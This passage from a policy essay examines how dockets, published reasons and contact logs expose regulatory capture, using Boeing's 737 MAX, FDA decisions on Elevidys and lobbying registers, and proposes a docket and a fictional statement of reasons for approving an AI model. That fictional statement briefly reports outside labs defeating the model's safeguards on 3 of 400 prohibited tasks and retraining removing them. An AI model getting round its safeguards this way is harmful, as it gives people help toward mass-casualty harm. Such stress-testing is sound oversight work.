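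Publishing the FAA's whole file would have been of limited help. MCAS began as a fairly mild system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and became a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speeds. Boeing did not consistently update its safety documents to match, so a reader of the docket might have studied an out-of-date design. The FAA had also delegated many of the approvals to Boeing's own staff, and the JATR team spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents and data that Boeing held. A docket limited to papers the FAA held could have missed some of these.

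The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". The charge is plausible but hard to separate from deception, since a regulator can be deceived without being captured. Boeing had assured the FAA that MCAS could activate only in one rare manoeuvre, and later admitted that an employee had learned otherwise and that the company had not corrected the record. The admission is good evidence of Boeing's action and intent, which most allegations of capture lack.

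Outsiders got somewhat further after the crashes. In 2020 the FAA invited public comments on its draft report on MAX pilot training. The passenger group Flyers Rights used FOIA to request the documents the FAA relied on when it let the aircraft fly again. The agency found more than 100, released some, and withheld or redacted most, including some of its own comments on Boeing's work. An appeals court ruled for the FAA in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2023).

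In that case, Flyers Rights argued that Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become part of the FAA's law, which an agency may not keep secret. The court disagreed because the methods were specific to the MAX and nobody had a right to use them for another aircraft. Most approvals concern a single product, so the same reasoning could keep the basis for many of them private.

Boeing also argued that even the tables of contents of its documents would give competitors "a roadmap" to its methods. If a regulator withheld a docket's index on those grounds, outsiders could not tell which documents were missing. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* now lists the titles of papers on MCAS, several safety analyses and complaints to the agency's safety hotline.

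### Decisions made early and files too large to read

The important choices may already have been made by the time a docket opens. The order behind the reactor programme said that the energy secretary "shall approve at least three reactors" before the department had reviewed any design under the programme. In June 2025 officials briefed company heads on the programme at the nuclear industry's main lobby group. A docket that opened with the first application would have recorded neither event. ACUS's starting point, the day of the proposal, is too late for most approvals because the firm and the regulator may already have agreed on the tests.

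Late posting does similar damage. If an agency posts a 2,000-page safety report a week before it decides, an outsider who needs a month to check it cannot get a reply into the record. Under the record rule, the outsider probably cannot use that reply in court either.

Very large dockets are hard to use even when officials post everything on time. House investigators received about 600,000 pages on the MAX, which would take one person more than three years to read at 500 pages every day. The committee had staff, two dozen official interviews and whistleblowers to show it where to look, and its investigation still took 18 months. JATR's specialists found the paperwork on MCAS so extensive and fragmented that they had difficulty telling whether Boeing had fully shown compliance. A small public-interest group would have little hope of using such a file without a good index.

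### Who can afford to use open records

Requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) partly show who benefits when records are open to everyone. In *FOIA, Inc* (2016), the law professor Margaret Kwoka examined six federal agencies' request logs for 2013 and found that businesses, not journalists or watchdog groups, dominated the requests at some of them. The table combines her percentages with the number of requests she studied, as reported by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship.

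| Agency | Requests studied | Commercial share |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 12,091 | 69% |
| Food and Drug Administration | 10,167 | 75% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 9,737 | 79% |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 4,420 | 96% |

Many of these companies wanted information about competitors, possible business partners or opponents in lawsuits. Others resold what they received. One charged $1,800 a year for access to a database of Defense Logistics Agency records it had obtained under FOIA.

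The public paid for most of the FDA's FOIA work. Kwoka's *Inside FOIA, Inc* (2016) reports that the agency spent about $33.6 million on FOIA in the 2013 fiscal year and recovered $328,438, or about 1% of the cost, in fees from commercial requesters. Kwoka argues that bulk requests from businesses may crowd out journalists and watchdogs by tying up FOIA staff. The crowding-out is an inference, because her data cover who made requests but don't record who gave up waiting.

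The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency both approve products, and at least three-quarters of the records requests at each were commercial. A rival firm's request might expose a bad approval, though the firm has no duty to share what it finds. Businesses do not dominate requests everywhere. Kwoka (2022) estimated that people seeking immigration records about themselves made about 54% of all federal requests. News organisations made 12% of requests at the NRC.

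Kwoka proposes that agencies publish the records people request most, which would give everyone free and equal access to them. About 80% of requests to the Environmental Protection Agency were for environmental records on a particular property, so the agency built a free search tool for them. The FDA's inspection reports are harder to publish. The agency issues 10,000 to 12,000 a year and receives requests for only about a quarter to a third of them. It released 93% of the requested reports in full, but staff had to read each one to find the few with confidential material. An approval agency could avoid much of that work by requiring applicants to file a redacted public copy of every document alongside the confidential one, so that staff would only have to check the redactions.

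### A minimum docket for one model approval

ACUS's list needs some changes before it would suit the approval of a frontier AI model. The docket has to open earlier, follow changes to the product and include evidence that the developer holds. It also needs a sealed annex, the part of the record that the regulator withholds from the public but opens to named, authorised reviewers. A minimum version could look like this:

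| Document | Who files it | When the public sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that talks have begun, and the agreed test plan | Regulator | Before testing starts |
| The standard the model must meet | Regulator | Before testing starts |
| Application, naming the exact model version, its safeguards and how the developer will release it | Developer | Within days of filing |
| Results of every planned test, including failed and abandoned ones | Developer and outside testers | Before the decision, with hazardous details in the sealed annex |
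| Every change to the model or its safeguards since testing, and the tests repeated afterwards | Developer | Within days of the change |
| The regulator's questions and the developer's answers | Both | Before the decision |
| Outside comments and the contact log | Regulator | As they arrive |
| Decision, conditions and statement of reasons | Regulator | On the day of the decision |
| Finished staff assessments, including dissents | Regulator | Soon after the decision |
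| Serious incidents and later changes to the model | Developer | For as long as the approval lasts |

Instead of the model weights, the developer could file a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the weights. Authorised reviewers could use the hash to check that the released model is the one the developer tested, and nobody could reconstruct the weights from it.

One index should cover both the public file and the sealed annex. It should list each document's neutral title, author, length, filing and posting dates, and the legal ground for withholding any of it. A named official should certify that the index is complete. The developer should supply a summary of perhaps 20 pages that links each safety claim to the document supporting it, so that a reader with only a day can check the most important claims.

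The regulator should wait a fixed period, such as 30 days, after posting the last important evidence before making its decision. If the developer changes the model or files a major new test result during that time, the period should start again.

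## Published reasons: what a regulator must explain and what that reveals

A docket may contain a worrying test result, but outsiders need the statement of reasons to tell whether the regulator took it seriously. If officials must publish reasons, one who wants to favour a firm has to find a respectable argument for the decision or put a weak one on paper. The difficulty depends on how much explanation the law requires, which varies widely between kinds of decision.

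### Chenery and the reasons an agency gave

The basic US rule on what a regulator must explain comes from an approval decision. In the late 1930s the Federal Water Service Corporation, which controlled utilities in 13 states, needed the Securities and Exchange Commission's approval to reorganise. While the commission was considering a series of plans, the company's managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares, about 8% of the total. The latest plan would have converted those shares into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The commission found no fraud, but it approved the plan only after the company agreed that the managers would surrender the shares for what they had paid plus interest. It explained that principles of fairness already established by the courts barred managers from trading in the company's shares while reorganisation plans were under consideration.

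The managers sued. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The commission now offered a better argument, that its long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground because the commission had not relied on it when it made the decision. An appeals court can uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, but it can't do the same for an agency when Congress has left the judgement to the agency. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts, by contrast, regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated.

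The commission then reconsidered the case, reached the same result and gave new reasons. It explained that managers who run a reorganisation can influence share prices and learn early what the regulator thinks. It argued that the temptation to exploit this position was serious enough to justify denying them the profit, even if they had done nothing wrong. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the new order, adding that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them.

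Under Chenery, an agency cannot win in court with reasons it thought of later, but it can still choose a result first and look for reasons afterwards. If a court rejects a captured agency's first explanation, the agency may get a chance to write a better one, though critics can then compare the two.

### State Farm and the option nobody discussed

The Supreme Court set a higher standard for an agency's reasoning in a case about car safety. A 1977 federal standard required carmakers to phase in either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which both protect people who don't buckle up. In February 1981 the Secretary of Transportation reopened the matter, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. Later that year the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) revoked the requirement.

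NHTSA explained that the facts had changed. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off. The requirement would cost about $1 billion and might save few lives.

Insurance companies challenged the decision. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, wrote that a court should not substitute its own judgement for the agency's, but that a decision is normally arbitrary if the agency:

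- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence;
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

White began with airbags. If the problem was that people would detach their belts, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which NHTSA still considered effective. Yet NHTSA did not discuss that option at all in its statement. Lawyers defending the decision told the Court that airbags might not suit small cars and that the public might dislike them. White applied Chenery and rejected these arguments because NHTSA had not made them itself. All nine justices agreed on this point.

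The justices split five to four over the automatic belts. NHTSA had said it could not count on belt use rising by even five percentage points. In surveys, belt use was more than twice as high in cars with automatic belts as in cars with ordinary ones. Justice White accepted that NHTSA could doubt the surveys, since the people who bought those cars were not typical and the cars would not start with the belt undone. But he held that an agency can't justify a decision merely by reciting the words "substantial uncertainty". NHTSA had not considered that an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so laziness would favour its use. The four dissenters thought NHTSA's explanation was adequate, though not a model.

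The Court told the agency to reconsider but did not order it to require airbags. According to a Department of Justice brief, the Secretary of Transportation then adopted a standard requiring airbags or other automatic protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

The 1981 decision had removed a requirement that cost carmakers money. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture if the industry brought it about, but White never asked whether it had. A court that reviews an agency's reasons can overturn a favour without proof of motive, which is useful because such proof is scarce. Because the court doesn't need that proof, outsiders can't tell from its ruling whether the agency was captured or just careless.

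### The thinner duty behind most licences

*State Farm* concerned a general rule, but courts also apply the arbitrariness test to approvals. Asimow (2023), in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, counts decisions on new drugs, bank charters and pipelines as informal adjudications. When an agency denies an application, the Administrative Procedure Act requires only "a brief statement of the grounds for denial" (5 U.S.C. 555(e)). The agency need not give even that if it is affirming an earlier denial or the reasons are self-explanatory.

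The duty still has some value. In a case about military discharges, the federal appeals court in Washington said that writing down reasons makes officials focus on the purposes of their decision and reduces the influence of "unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice". But a very short explanation can satisfy the courts. In *Camp v. Pitts*, the bank regulator refused a charter after concluding that the factors supporting a new bank in the area "are not favorable". The Supreme Court called this explanation curt but sufficient, because it made clear that the regulator thought the bank would be uneconomic.

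A regulator could use such a sentence to refuse any bank in any town. An official protecting an established bank from a new competitor could have written it as easily as an honest official. A practical test for boilerplate is whether the explanation would still make sense with a different applicant's name.

Section 555(e) does not apply when an agency approves a request. The agency still needs reasons that would survive in court, but only if someone sues, and Asimow notes that a lawsuit isn't feasible for the vast majority of people unhappy with an informal decision. What the public learns about an approval therefore depends mostly on the statute for that industry, and the one for medicines is among the most demanding.

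### What the FDA has to publish about a new drug

When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish an "action package" within 30 days. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 355*, the package includes the documents the FDA generated during its review, the label and the responsible directors' decision documents. It also names the officials who took part, if they consent, but excludes trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For other drugs, the FDA must publish the package only if three people request it under FOIA.

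The most useful document for detecting favouritism is the summary review, which the FDA must normally publish within 48 hours of approval. It must set out what each group of reviewers concluded, where they disagreed with the company or each other, and how the agency resolved the disagreement. A senior official can overrule the scientists, but the law forbids managers to alter a scientific review once it is final.

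### Elevidys

The FDA's two decisions on Elevidys, a gene therapy made by the US company Sarepta, show how much these documents can reveal. Elevidys treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease in which muscles lack the protein dystrophin and gradually fail. Even with the best care, median life expectancy is 41 years. A single infusion gives the muscles a gene for micro-dystrophin, a shortened version of the protein.

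Sarepta first asked for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a measurable change in the body, such as the level of a protein, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The only trial that both sides found informative had randomly assigned 41 children aged 4 to 7 to Elevidys or a placebo. Overall, the treated children did no better than the placebo group on the North Star Ambulatory Assessment, a movement scale from 0 to 34.

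Pink Sheet's *Sarepta’s Elevidys* reported that the FDA's clinical, statistical and clinical pharmacology teams all recommended rejecting the gene therapy. Outside advisers voted eight to six for approval after families showed videos of children who seemed to have improved. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, urged the reviewers to consider such videos. They replied that the videos could not show whether micro-dystrophin predicted a benefit, according to Pink Sheet's *Let’s Go To The Video*.

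Marks overruled the reviewers in June 2023. In his *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2023), he agreed with most of their assessment but drew a different conclusion about children aged 4 and 5, whose scores had risen by 4.3 points on Elevidys and 1.9 on placebo. He acknowledged that the researchers had not planned to test this age group separately, and that the data linking the protein to better scores came from only eight treated children. He limited the approval to ages 4 and 5. He worried that an ineffective dose could leave older children with antibodies that would rule out a better gene therapy later. He also required Sarepta to complete a larger trial already under way.

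That trial compared Elevidys with a placebo in 125 boys aged 4 to 7. The table gives the difference between the groups after a year. A negative time means the treated boys were faster. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–7 | All boys | p-value, all boys |
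|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement scale (main measure) | +1.32 points | +0.06 points | +0.65 points | 0.24 |
| Time to rise from the floor | −0.50 s | −0.78 s | −0.64 s | 0.0025 |
| Time to walk or run 10 metres | −0.33 s | −0.52 s | −0.42 s | 0.0048 |
| Time to climb four stairs | – | – | −0.36 s | 0.041 |
| Time to walk or run 100 metres | – | – | −3.29 s | 0.19 |

The trial failed on its main measure, even in the youngest boys, for whom the p-value was 0.09. In a memo quoted by MedCity News, the staff concluded that "the totality of the data does not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness". They opposed both full approval for the youngest group and any extension to other patients.

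In June 2024 Marks overruled them again, giving full approval for patients aged 4 and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. His second *Center Director Decisional Memo* (2024) emphasised the timed tests, two of which had been the main measure for other Duchenne drugs. He also cited the biology of the disease and a fall in creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle.

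His argument has some support, since the results of the shorter timed tests were all in the same direction. But researchers name a main measure in advance because some measures will look good by chance if they check enough of them.

### What outsiders could learn from the memos

The FDA released the first memo the day after the approval, as BioPharma Dive reported, and anyone can now compare it with the second. In 2023 Marks relied on an advantage of 2.4 points on the movement scale among the youngest children. In the larger trial that advantage shrank to 1.3 points, and he relied on other measures instead. He had a fair reason to reconsider older children, because they gained at least as much as younger ones on the timed tests. But he did not return to the problem of antibodies in the second memo, writing only that rival gene therapies had yet to win approval.

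The second memo also shows how little evidence there was on patients who could not walk. The company had treated eight of them in the trial it submitted. Marks compared arm movement in six of the eight with records of untreated patients, and inferred the rest from boys who could walk. Seventeen of those boys had protein measurements, and the protein level explained about a third of the variation in two of the timed tests.

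A reader can even find a mistake in the arithmetic. Marks gave the improvement in the speed of rising from the floor as 0.4 rises per second, but the range he gave beside it was 0.02 to 0.07, so the true figure was presumably 0.04. He called 0.4 well above 0.023, the published threshold for a change that is meaningful to patients. A gain of 0.04 would still exceed that threshold, but it would be less than twice as large instead of 17 times.

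Outside groups used the documents. The campaign group Public Citizen criticised both approvals in a report, and BioCentury's commentary *FDA’s different Peter principle problem* accused Marks of disregarding the competence of long-serving staff. KFF Health News' *Despite Staff Opposition, FDA Official OKs Sarepta’s Duchenne Gene Therapy* reported that, by the news site STAT's count, 2024 was the third time Sarepta had persuaded a top FDA official to overrule staff and approve one of its Duchenne drugs.

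Three such decisions for one company justify investigation but do not establish capture. Marks had other possible motives, including sympathy for families with few alternatives. He also refused to give way in 2023, when he told Sarepta in a teleconference that the age limit was not negotiable, according to Pink Sheet's *Elevidys’ Age-Restricted Indication Not Negotiable, CBER’s Peter Marks Told Sarepta*. The memos explain his view of the evidence but reveal much less about what the company said to him. Private contacts of that kind were central to the dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab.

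In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, and that November the FDA limited the approval to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning. Marks had described the safety data on patients who could not walk as limited, so the published reasons showed where the evidence was weakest. The deaths concern safety, on which the reviewers and Marks had agreed, so they do not prove that the reviewers were right about effectiveness.

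### The same trial in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes an assessment report on each medicine it evaluates, whether it recommends approval or refusal, with a plain-language overview in the European Union's official languages. Sarepta's partner Roche applied to the EMA for conditional authorisation of Elevidys for children aged 3 to 7 who could walk. The agency recommended refusal on the basis of the same 125-child trial, citing the 0.65-point difference and finding that effectiveness was not demonstrated even in a subgroup that seemed to respond better (EMA, *Elevidys*, 2025). Roche maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Fallout Continues With EU’s Negative Opinion of Elevidys in Ambulatory Patients*.

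Because both agencies gave specific reasons, outsiders can see where they disagreed. Marks saw a moderate correlation between protein levels and two of the timed tests, while the EMA could not link protein levels to better movement. Other scientists can examine that question, which they would have had to guess at from the verdicts alone. The disagreement doesn't imply that either agency favoured anyone, since regulators can weigh uncertain evidence differently.

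The European procedure also makes reasons public earlier. The EMA only advises, and the European Commission takes the binding decision. The EMA adopted its opinion on Elevidys on 24 July 2025 and the Commission issued the refusal on 24 September, so critics and supporters had two months to respond to the reasons before the decision became final.

### Rejection letters

The FDA explains a rejection in a "complete response letter" to the company. For years it kept most of these letters private unless it later approved the drug, so patients and investors had to rely on the company's account. HMP Global Learning Network (2025) cites a 2015 FDA analysis, which found that companies' announcements omitted 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. When the FDA had asked for a new trial, companies didn't mention the request 40% of the time.

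In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of its complete response letters and called this "radical transparency". Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all the letters concerned products the agency later approved, and that most were already public in the approval files. The new database mainly made them easier to find.

The larger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never had access to such letters. One lawyer told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the policy might break the FDA's own disclosure rules. If so, a company could sue to block it.

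Publishing rejection letters promptly helps outsiders look for favouritism. They can compare how strictly the agency treats similar products from an established firm and a newcomer, and check whether a later approval dealt with the problems raised in the letter. If the FDA rejects a drug because it lacks a second trial and approves it a year later without one, the agency should explain what changed in its statement of reasons for the approval.

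### Dissent without a document, and reasons that come too late

Reviewers' disagreements can disappear from the record even if no one alters a final review. Each scientific discipline at the FDA used to write its own review, but in June 2019 the agency announced that it had begun using a single joint document instead. Public Citizen requested the individual reviews behind the joint review of Balversa, a prescription drug, and sued when the FDA did not respond. The FDA then told the group that it had no such records.

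Nothing in that case shows that anyone suppressed a dissent, and the summary review still has to record disagreements. But the ban on altering a final review doesn't protect an objection that its author never wrote up separately. Reviewers who must agree on a shared text also have to dissent in front of their colleagues, which the Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest is hardest for newcomers. The Elevidys dispute was easy to follow because the clinical and statistical reviewers had each written up their own conclusions.

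Late publication is a simpler problem. In *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval*, Elizabeth Barbehenn complained for Public Citizen that the FDA was slow to post approval files and asked it to post them within three months. The current deadlines of 48 hours and 30 days are much shorter, but both start from the approval, when it is too late for outsiders to correct the decision. In 2023 the FDA presented its analysis of Elevidys at a public meeting of advisers about six weeks before approving it. The 2024 memo mentions no such meeting before the much wider approval.

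### Summaries of AI medical devices

The FDA also publishes summaries of the AI medical devices it lets onto the market, such as software that looks for disease in scans. Researchers have used these summaries to check the evidence behind the devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) recorded whether each summary covered study design, accuracy, safety and bias. A census of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), searched for registered trials and published studies of patient outcomes and found that only three devices had been tested on them. A device can read scans accurately without helping patients, so a summary that reports only accuracy leaves out much of what a doctor would want to know.

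Europe requires less in this field. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) explains that EU law requires public summaries only for implants and devices in the highest risk class, so most AI devices have none. Outsiders must rely on what companies choose to publish. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products on a 55-point scale, and the scores ranged from 3.5 to 33.5. The documentation described inputs and outputs for all 14 products, but it included the source of the training data for only five and the collection dates for only three.

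Companies evidently publish the easy items and leave out the rest, so a reader can't tell whether a missing test went badly or never happened. A regulator could solve this with a fixed form that allows "not tested" as an answer but doesn't allow blanks. The form would work for AI models as well as devices, and it would make boilerplate harder to write.

### Does explaining decisions slow regulators down?

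Critics usually object that if agencies must give reasons, they will spend years defending themselves against lawsuits or will give up, a problem legal scholars call "ossification". The car safety standard seems to be an example. By 1983, after 16 years and about 60 government notices, drivers still had no guarantee of automatic protection.

The courts were responsible for only part of that delay. Appeals courts had twice upheld the basic requirement. Drivers hated one way of meeting it, a device that stopped the car from starting until people buckled up, so Congress banned that device in 1974. Three successive Secretaries of Transportation then suspended, restored and reopened the requirement. The 1983 ruling that the agency must give reasons slowed its attempt to abandon the standard, not its attempt to regulate.

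Research on the wider question is divided. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), argued that the courts had pushed NHTSA away from writing safety rules and towards ordering recalls, which were easier to defend. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), measured the volume and speed of federal rulemaking and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious problem. Both may be right, since one heavily litigated agency can stop making rules while most others continue.

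Approvals are probably less exposed to delay. A drug reviewer has to analyse the evidence anyway to make a recommendation, so publishing the analysis mainly adds the work of removing confidential material. The FDA released Marks's first memo within a day. Litigation is the larger risk. The Chenery dispute lasted more than five years from the commission's first order, and few technology companies could wait that long. A legislature that wanted published reasons without such delays could set short deadlines for lawsuits and let an approval stand while a court considers it, unless the challenger shows a serious danger.

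### A specimen statement of reasons

Marks's first memo required a further trial but did not specify what result would end the approval. When the trial failed on its main measure, the FDA widened the approval. A statement of reasons for an AI model could avoid this by setting the grounds for withdrawal in advance. In the fictional example below, a regulator called the Authority approves Larch 3, a model made by a company called Corvane. The document numbers refer to the docket's index.

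| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | Corvane may offer Larch 3, version 3.0.2, over the internet. It may not release the model weights or let customers retrain the model. |
| Standard applied | The developer must show that the model, with its safeguards, does not give people without specialist training substantial help in causing mass casualties. |
| Evidence | Two outside laboratories spent 600 hours trying to defeat the safeguards (documents 14 and 22). They succeeded on 3 of 400 prohibited tasks. Corvane changed the safeguards, and the laboratories could not repeat any of the three (document 31). The tasks themselves are in the sealed annex. |
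| Contrary evidence | In a test with 60 novices, those who used the model scored 9 points higher out of 100 on planning a hazardous task (document 27). The difference could be due to chance, but the Authority cannot rule out a real effect. A university group showed that retraining removes the safeguards (document 40). The Authority agrees and has prohibited retraining for that reason. |
| Staff dissent | Two of seven reviewers recommended refusal until Corvane repeats the novice test with at least 300 people (document 45). The director agrees that the test was too small. She approved the model because the laboratories found that the safeguards blocked the steps novices find hardest, and because the Authority can suspend access within a day. |
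| Conditions | Corvane must complete the larger novice test within four months, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and obtain permission before weakening any safeguard. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | The Authority will suspend the approval if novices with the model score 5 or more points higher in the larger test, if the safeguards fail on more than 1% of prohibited tasks in any later test, or if Corvane misses the four-month deadline. |

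## Logs of meetings and registers of lobbying

Contact logs and lobbying registers can reveal private contacts that published reasons, such as Marks's memos on Elevidys, leave out. How much they reveal depends on which conversations the law requires people to disclose. A US appeals court considered that question in a 1977 case about television and a 1981 case about coal.

### Home Box Office and the second record

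In the early 1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was rewriting its rules on which films and sports events pay-television companies could show. It heard oral argument in October 1974 and adopted the main rules in March 1975. Home Box Office and others sued. When the federal appeals court in Washington learned of private lobbying, it ordered the FCC to list every such contact during the proceeding. The list was more than 60 pages long and included almost every party to the case.

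According to the court's 1977 opinion in *Home Box Office Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, reproduced by OpenJurist, broadcasters met FCC officials about 18 times between the oral argument and the decision. Cable companies met them nine times, film and sports interests five times each, and public-interest groups not at all.

Much of the judges' complaint was that they could not tell whether these meetings had changed the rules. In December 1974, broadcasters had told FCC staff what kind of regulation they "could live with". If they had kept that position out of their public comments, nobody else had a chance to answer it. The court found it intolerable that the public and the judges might see one record while the commission and those "in the know" used another.

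It therefore set a rule that once an agency publishes a proposal, officials working on it should refuse to discuss it privately with interested parties. If a private contact happens anyway, the agency must immediately put the letter, or a summary of the conversation, in the public file. Earlier contacts can generally stay private unless the agency based its action on what it heard. That exception is large, since an agency may settle the main points of a rule before proposing it.

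### What Sierra Club v. Costle took back

The same court, the D.C. Circuit, soon narrowed the rule in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a case about the Environmental Protection Agency's limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The Environmental Defense Fund alleged that the agency had been ready to adopt a limit of 0.55 pounds per million British thermal units of heat, but adopted 1.2 pounds instead after an "ex parte blitz" by the coal industry.

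The agency had received almost 300 written comments after its deadline and had put them all in the docket. The fund also objected to nine meetings. The agency had docketed summaries of seven. The judges described one of these, a 49-word note on a meeting with the Senate majority leader and coal industry officials, as "not very informative". The fund learned of the other two, a White House briefing for the president and a briefing for Senate staff, only by using FOIA to obtain an official's calendar.

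The court upheld the limits. The Clean Air Act did not forbid private contacts, and the Supreme Court had warned lower courts in 1978 not to invent procedures that Congress had not required. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981), the judges read the Act as requiring docket summaries of important conversations. They excused the omission of a White House briefing from the docket because the rule still needed factual support in the record.

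*Costle* left the stricter approach in place for decisions that resemble court cases, including those that settle "conflicting private claims to a valuable privilege". Two companies competing for one television channel fit that description, but a company applying to sell a drug fits it less well because no rival has a claim to the same approval. The Administrative Procedure Act's ban on ex parte contacts covers only formal, trial-type proceedings, which leaves out most approvals. The public therefore has less protection under US law from a single applicant's private contacts with officials than competing applicants have from each other's.

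### Permit but disclose

The FCC now prohibits private presentations by default, under eCFR's *Restricted proceedings*, but allows them in many listed proceedings if the visitor reports them. eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* sets out what the visitor must file:

- a memo that names everyone who took part and summarises all the data and arguments presented, usually in more than one or two sentences;
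- any document shown or given to staff;
- a redacted public copy of anything the visitor wants to keep confidential.

The memo on a meeting with the FCC is due within two business days. The commission bars most contacts in the last days before a vote. If a meeting takes place in that period, the memo is due the same day, and opponents have one more business day to reply. The FCC publishes a list of new filings, generally at least twice a week. Staff can ask for corrections and should report repeated violations to the commission's general counsel.

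*Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) tightened disclosure at the FCC by requiring a memo for every oral ex parte presentation, including those that only repeated arguments already on file. Without this requirement, visitors could skip the memo by deciding for themselves that they had said nothing new.

The FCC's system for disclosing meetings covers some approvals, including applications for satellites and undersea cable landings. But if a proceeding has only one party, that party and the FCC may talk freely without disclosing anything. There may therefore be no public record of the conversations behind an uncontested application, which is where outsiders most need help. When a meeting is disclosed, the visitor writes the memo, which may omit an official's encouraging reply.

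### Other logs and registers

The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important federal rules before agencies publish them. A 1993 executive order requires it to log its contacts with outsiders about those rules. The European Commission began publishing its leaders' meetings with interest groups in 2014, and in 2025 it extended the practice to all its managers. The European Union also runs a Transparency Register of lobbyists. Canada's Lobbying Act and the US Lobbying Disclosure Act make lobbyists and their employers responsible for reporting.

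| System | Who reports | What triggers a report | What readers see | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House log | OIRA | A meeting or call with an outsider about a rule under review | Date, participants, rule and documents handed over | Most of what people said; approvals of single products |
| European Commission meetings | Commissioners, their advisers and managers | A planned meeting with an interest group about policy | Date, organisation and subject, with minutes since 2025 | Chance encounters; meetings with junior staff |
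| EU Transparency Register | The lobbying organisation | Work to influence EU policy; many meetings require registration | Clients, approximate spending and laws of interest | Individual conversations |
| Canada's monthly reports | The lobbyist or the employer's senior officer | A conversation with a senior official, arranged in advance | Date, official's name and broad subject, by the 15th of the next month | Emails; unplanned talks; junior officials |
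| US Lobbying Disclosure Act | Lobbying firms and employers of lobbyists | A lobbyist with more than one contact who spends at least 20% of the time worked for a client on lobbying | Quarterly spending, issues and agencies contacted | Dates; officials' names; people below the 20% threshold |

Most of these systems leave out much of what happens during an approval. Canada exempts a company's communications with an official about how that official applies a law to the company, which seems to cover most talks about a pending application. The European Commission's 2014 rules excluded meetings held as part of a formal administrative procedure, and the EU register exempts submissions made by a party to such a procedure. The US Act mentions permits and licences but counts contacts only with members of Congress, their staff, and the president's appointees and other top officials, so a company can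 talk to the career scientists reviewing its product without reporting it.

A reader can check a log against a register only if both identify the same meeting. Canada's lobbying reports give the date and the official's name, so a journalist could compare them with a minister's diary. The US reports identify only the agency, which makes the comparison almost impossible.

### What the logs revealed

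Several financial agencies chose to publish lists of the meetings they held while writing rules under the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec used these lists to study who had met officials about the Volcker Rule, a ban on banks trading with their own money, before the agencies proposed it. Banks and their associations accounted for 93% of the meetings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*.

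This figure measures access rather than influence. Banks had to comply with the ban and knew most about how it would affect trading, so even an honest regulator would have met them often. Still, a regulator that meets almost entirely with one side will probably learn about that side's problems in much more detail.

A similar pattern appears in the White House log on a smaller scale. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, counted 65 OIRA meetings on four environmental rules, 51 of them with industry. The log had too little detail about these meetings for the group, so it filed a FOIA request for more. SEJ's *Enviros File FOIA Suit Seeking Details About White House EPA Meetings* reports that the group sued after OIRA failed to respond.

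*Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review. It used a statistical model to allow for differences between the rules that attracted lobbying and those that did not. Rules were more likely to change during review if groups had lobbied the White House about them. The same was true when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. The model cannot fully rule out that lobbyists may have picked rules the White House already meant to change.

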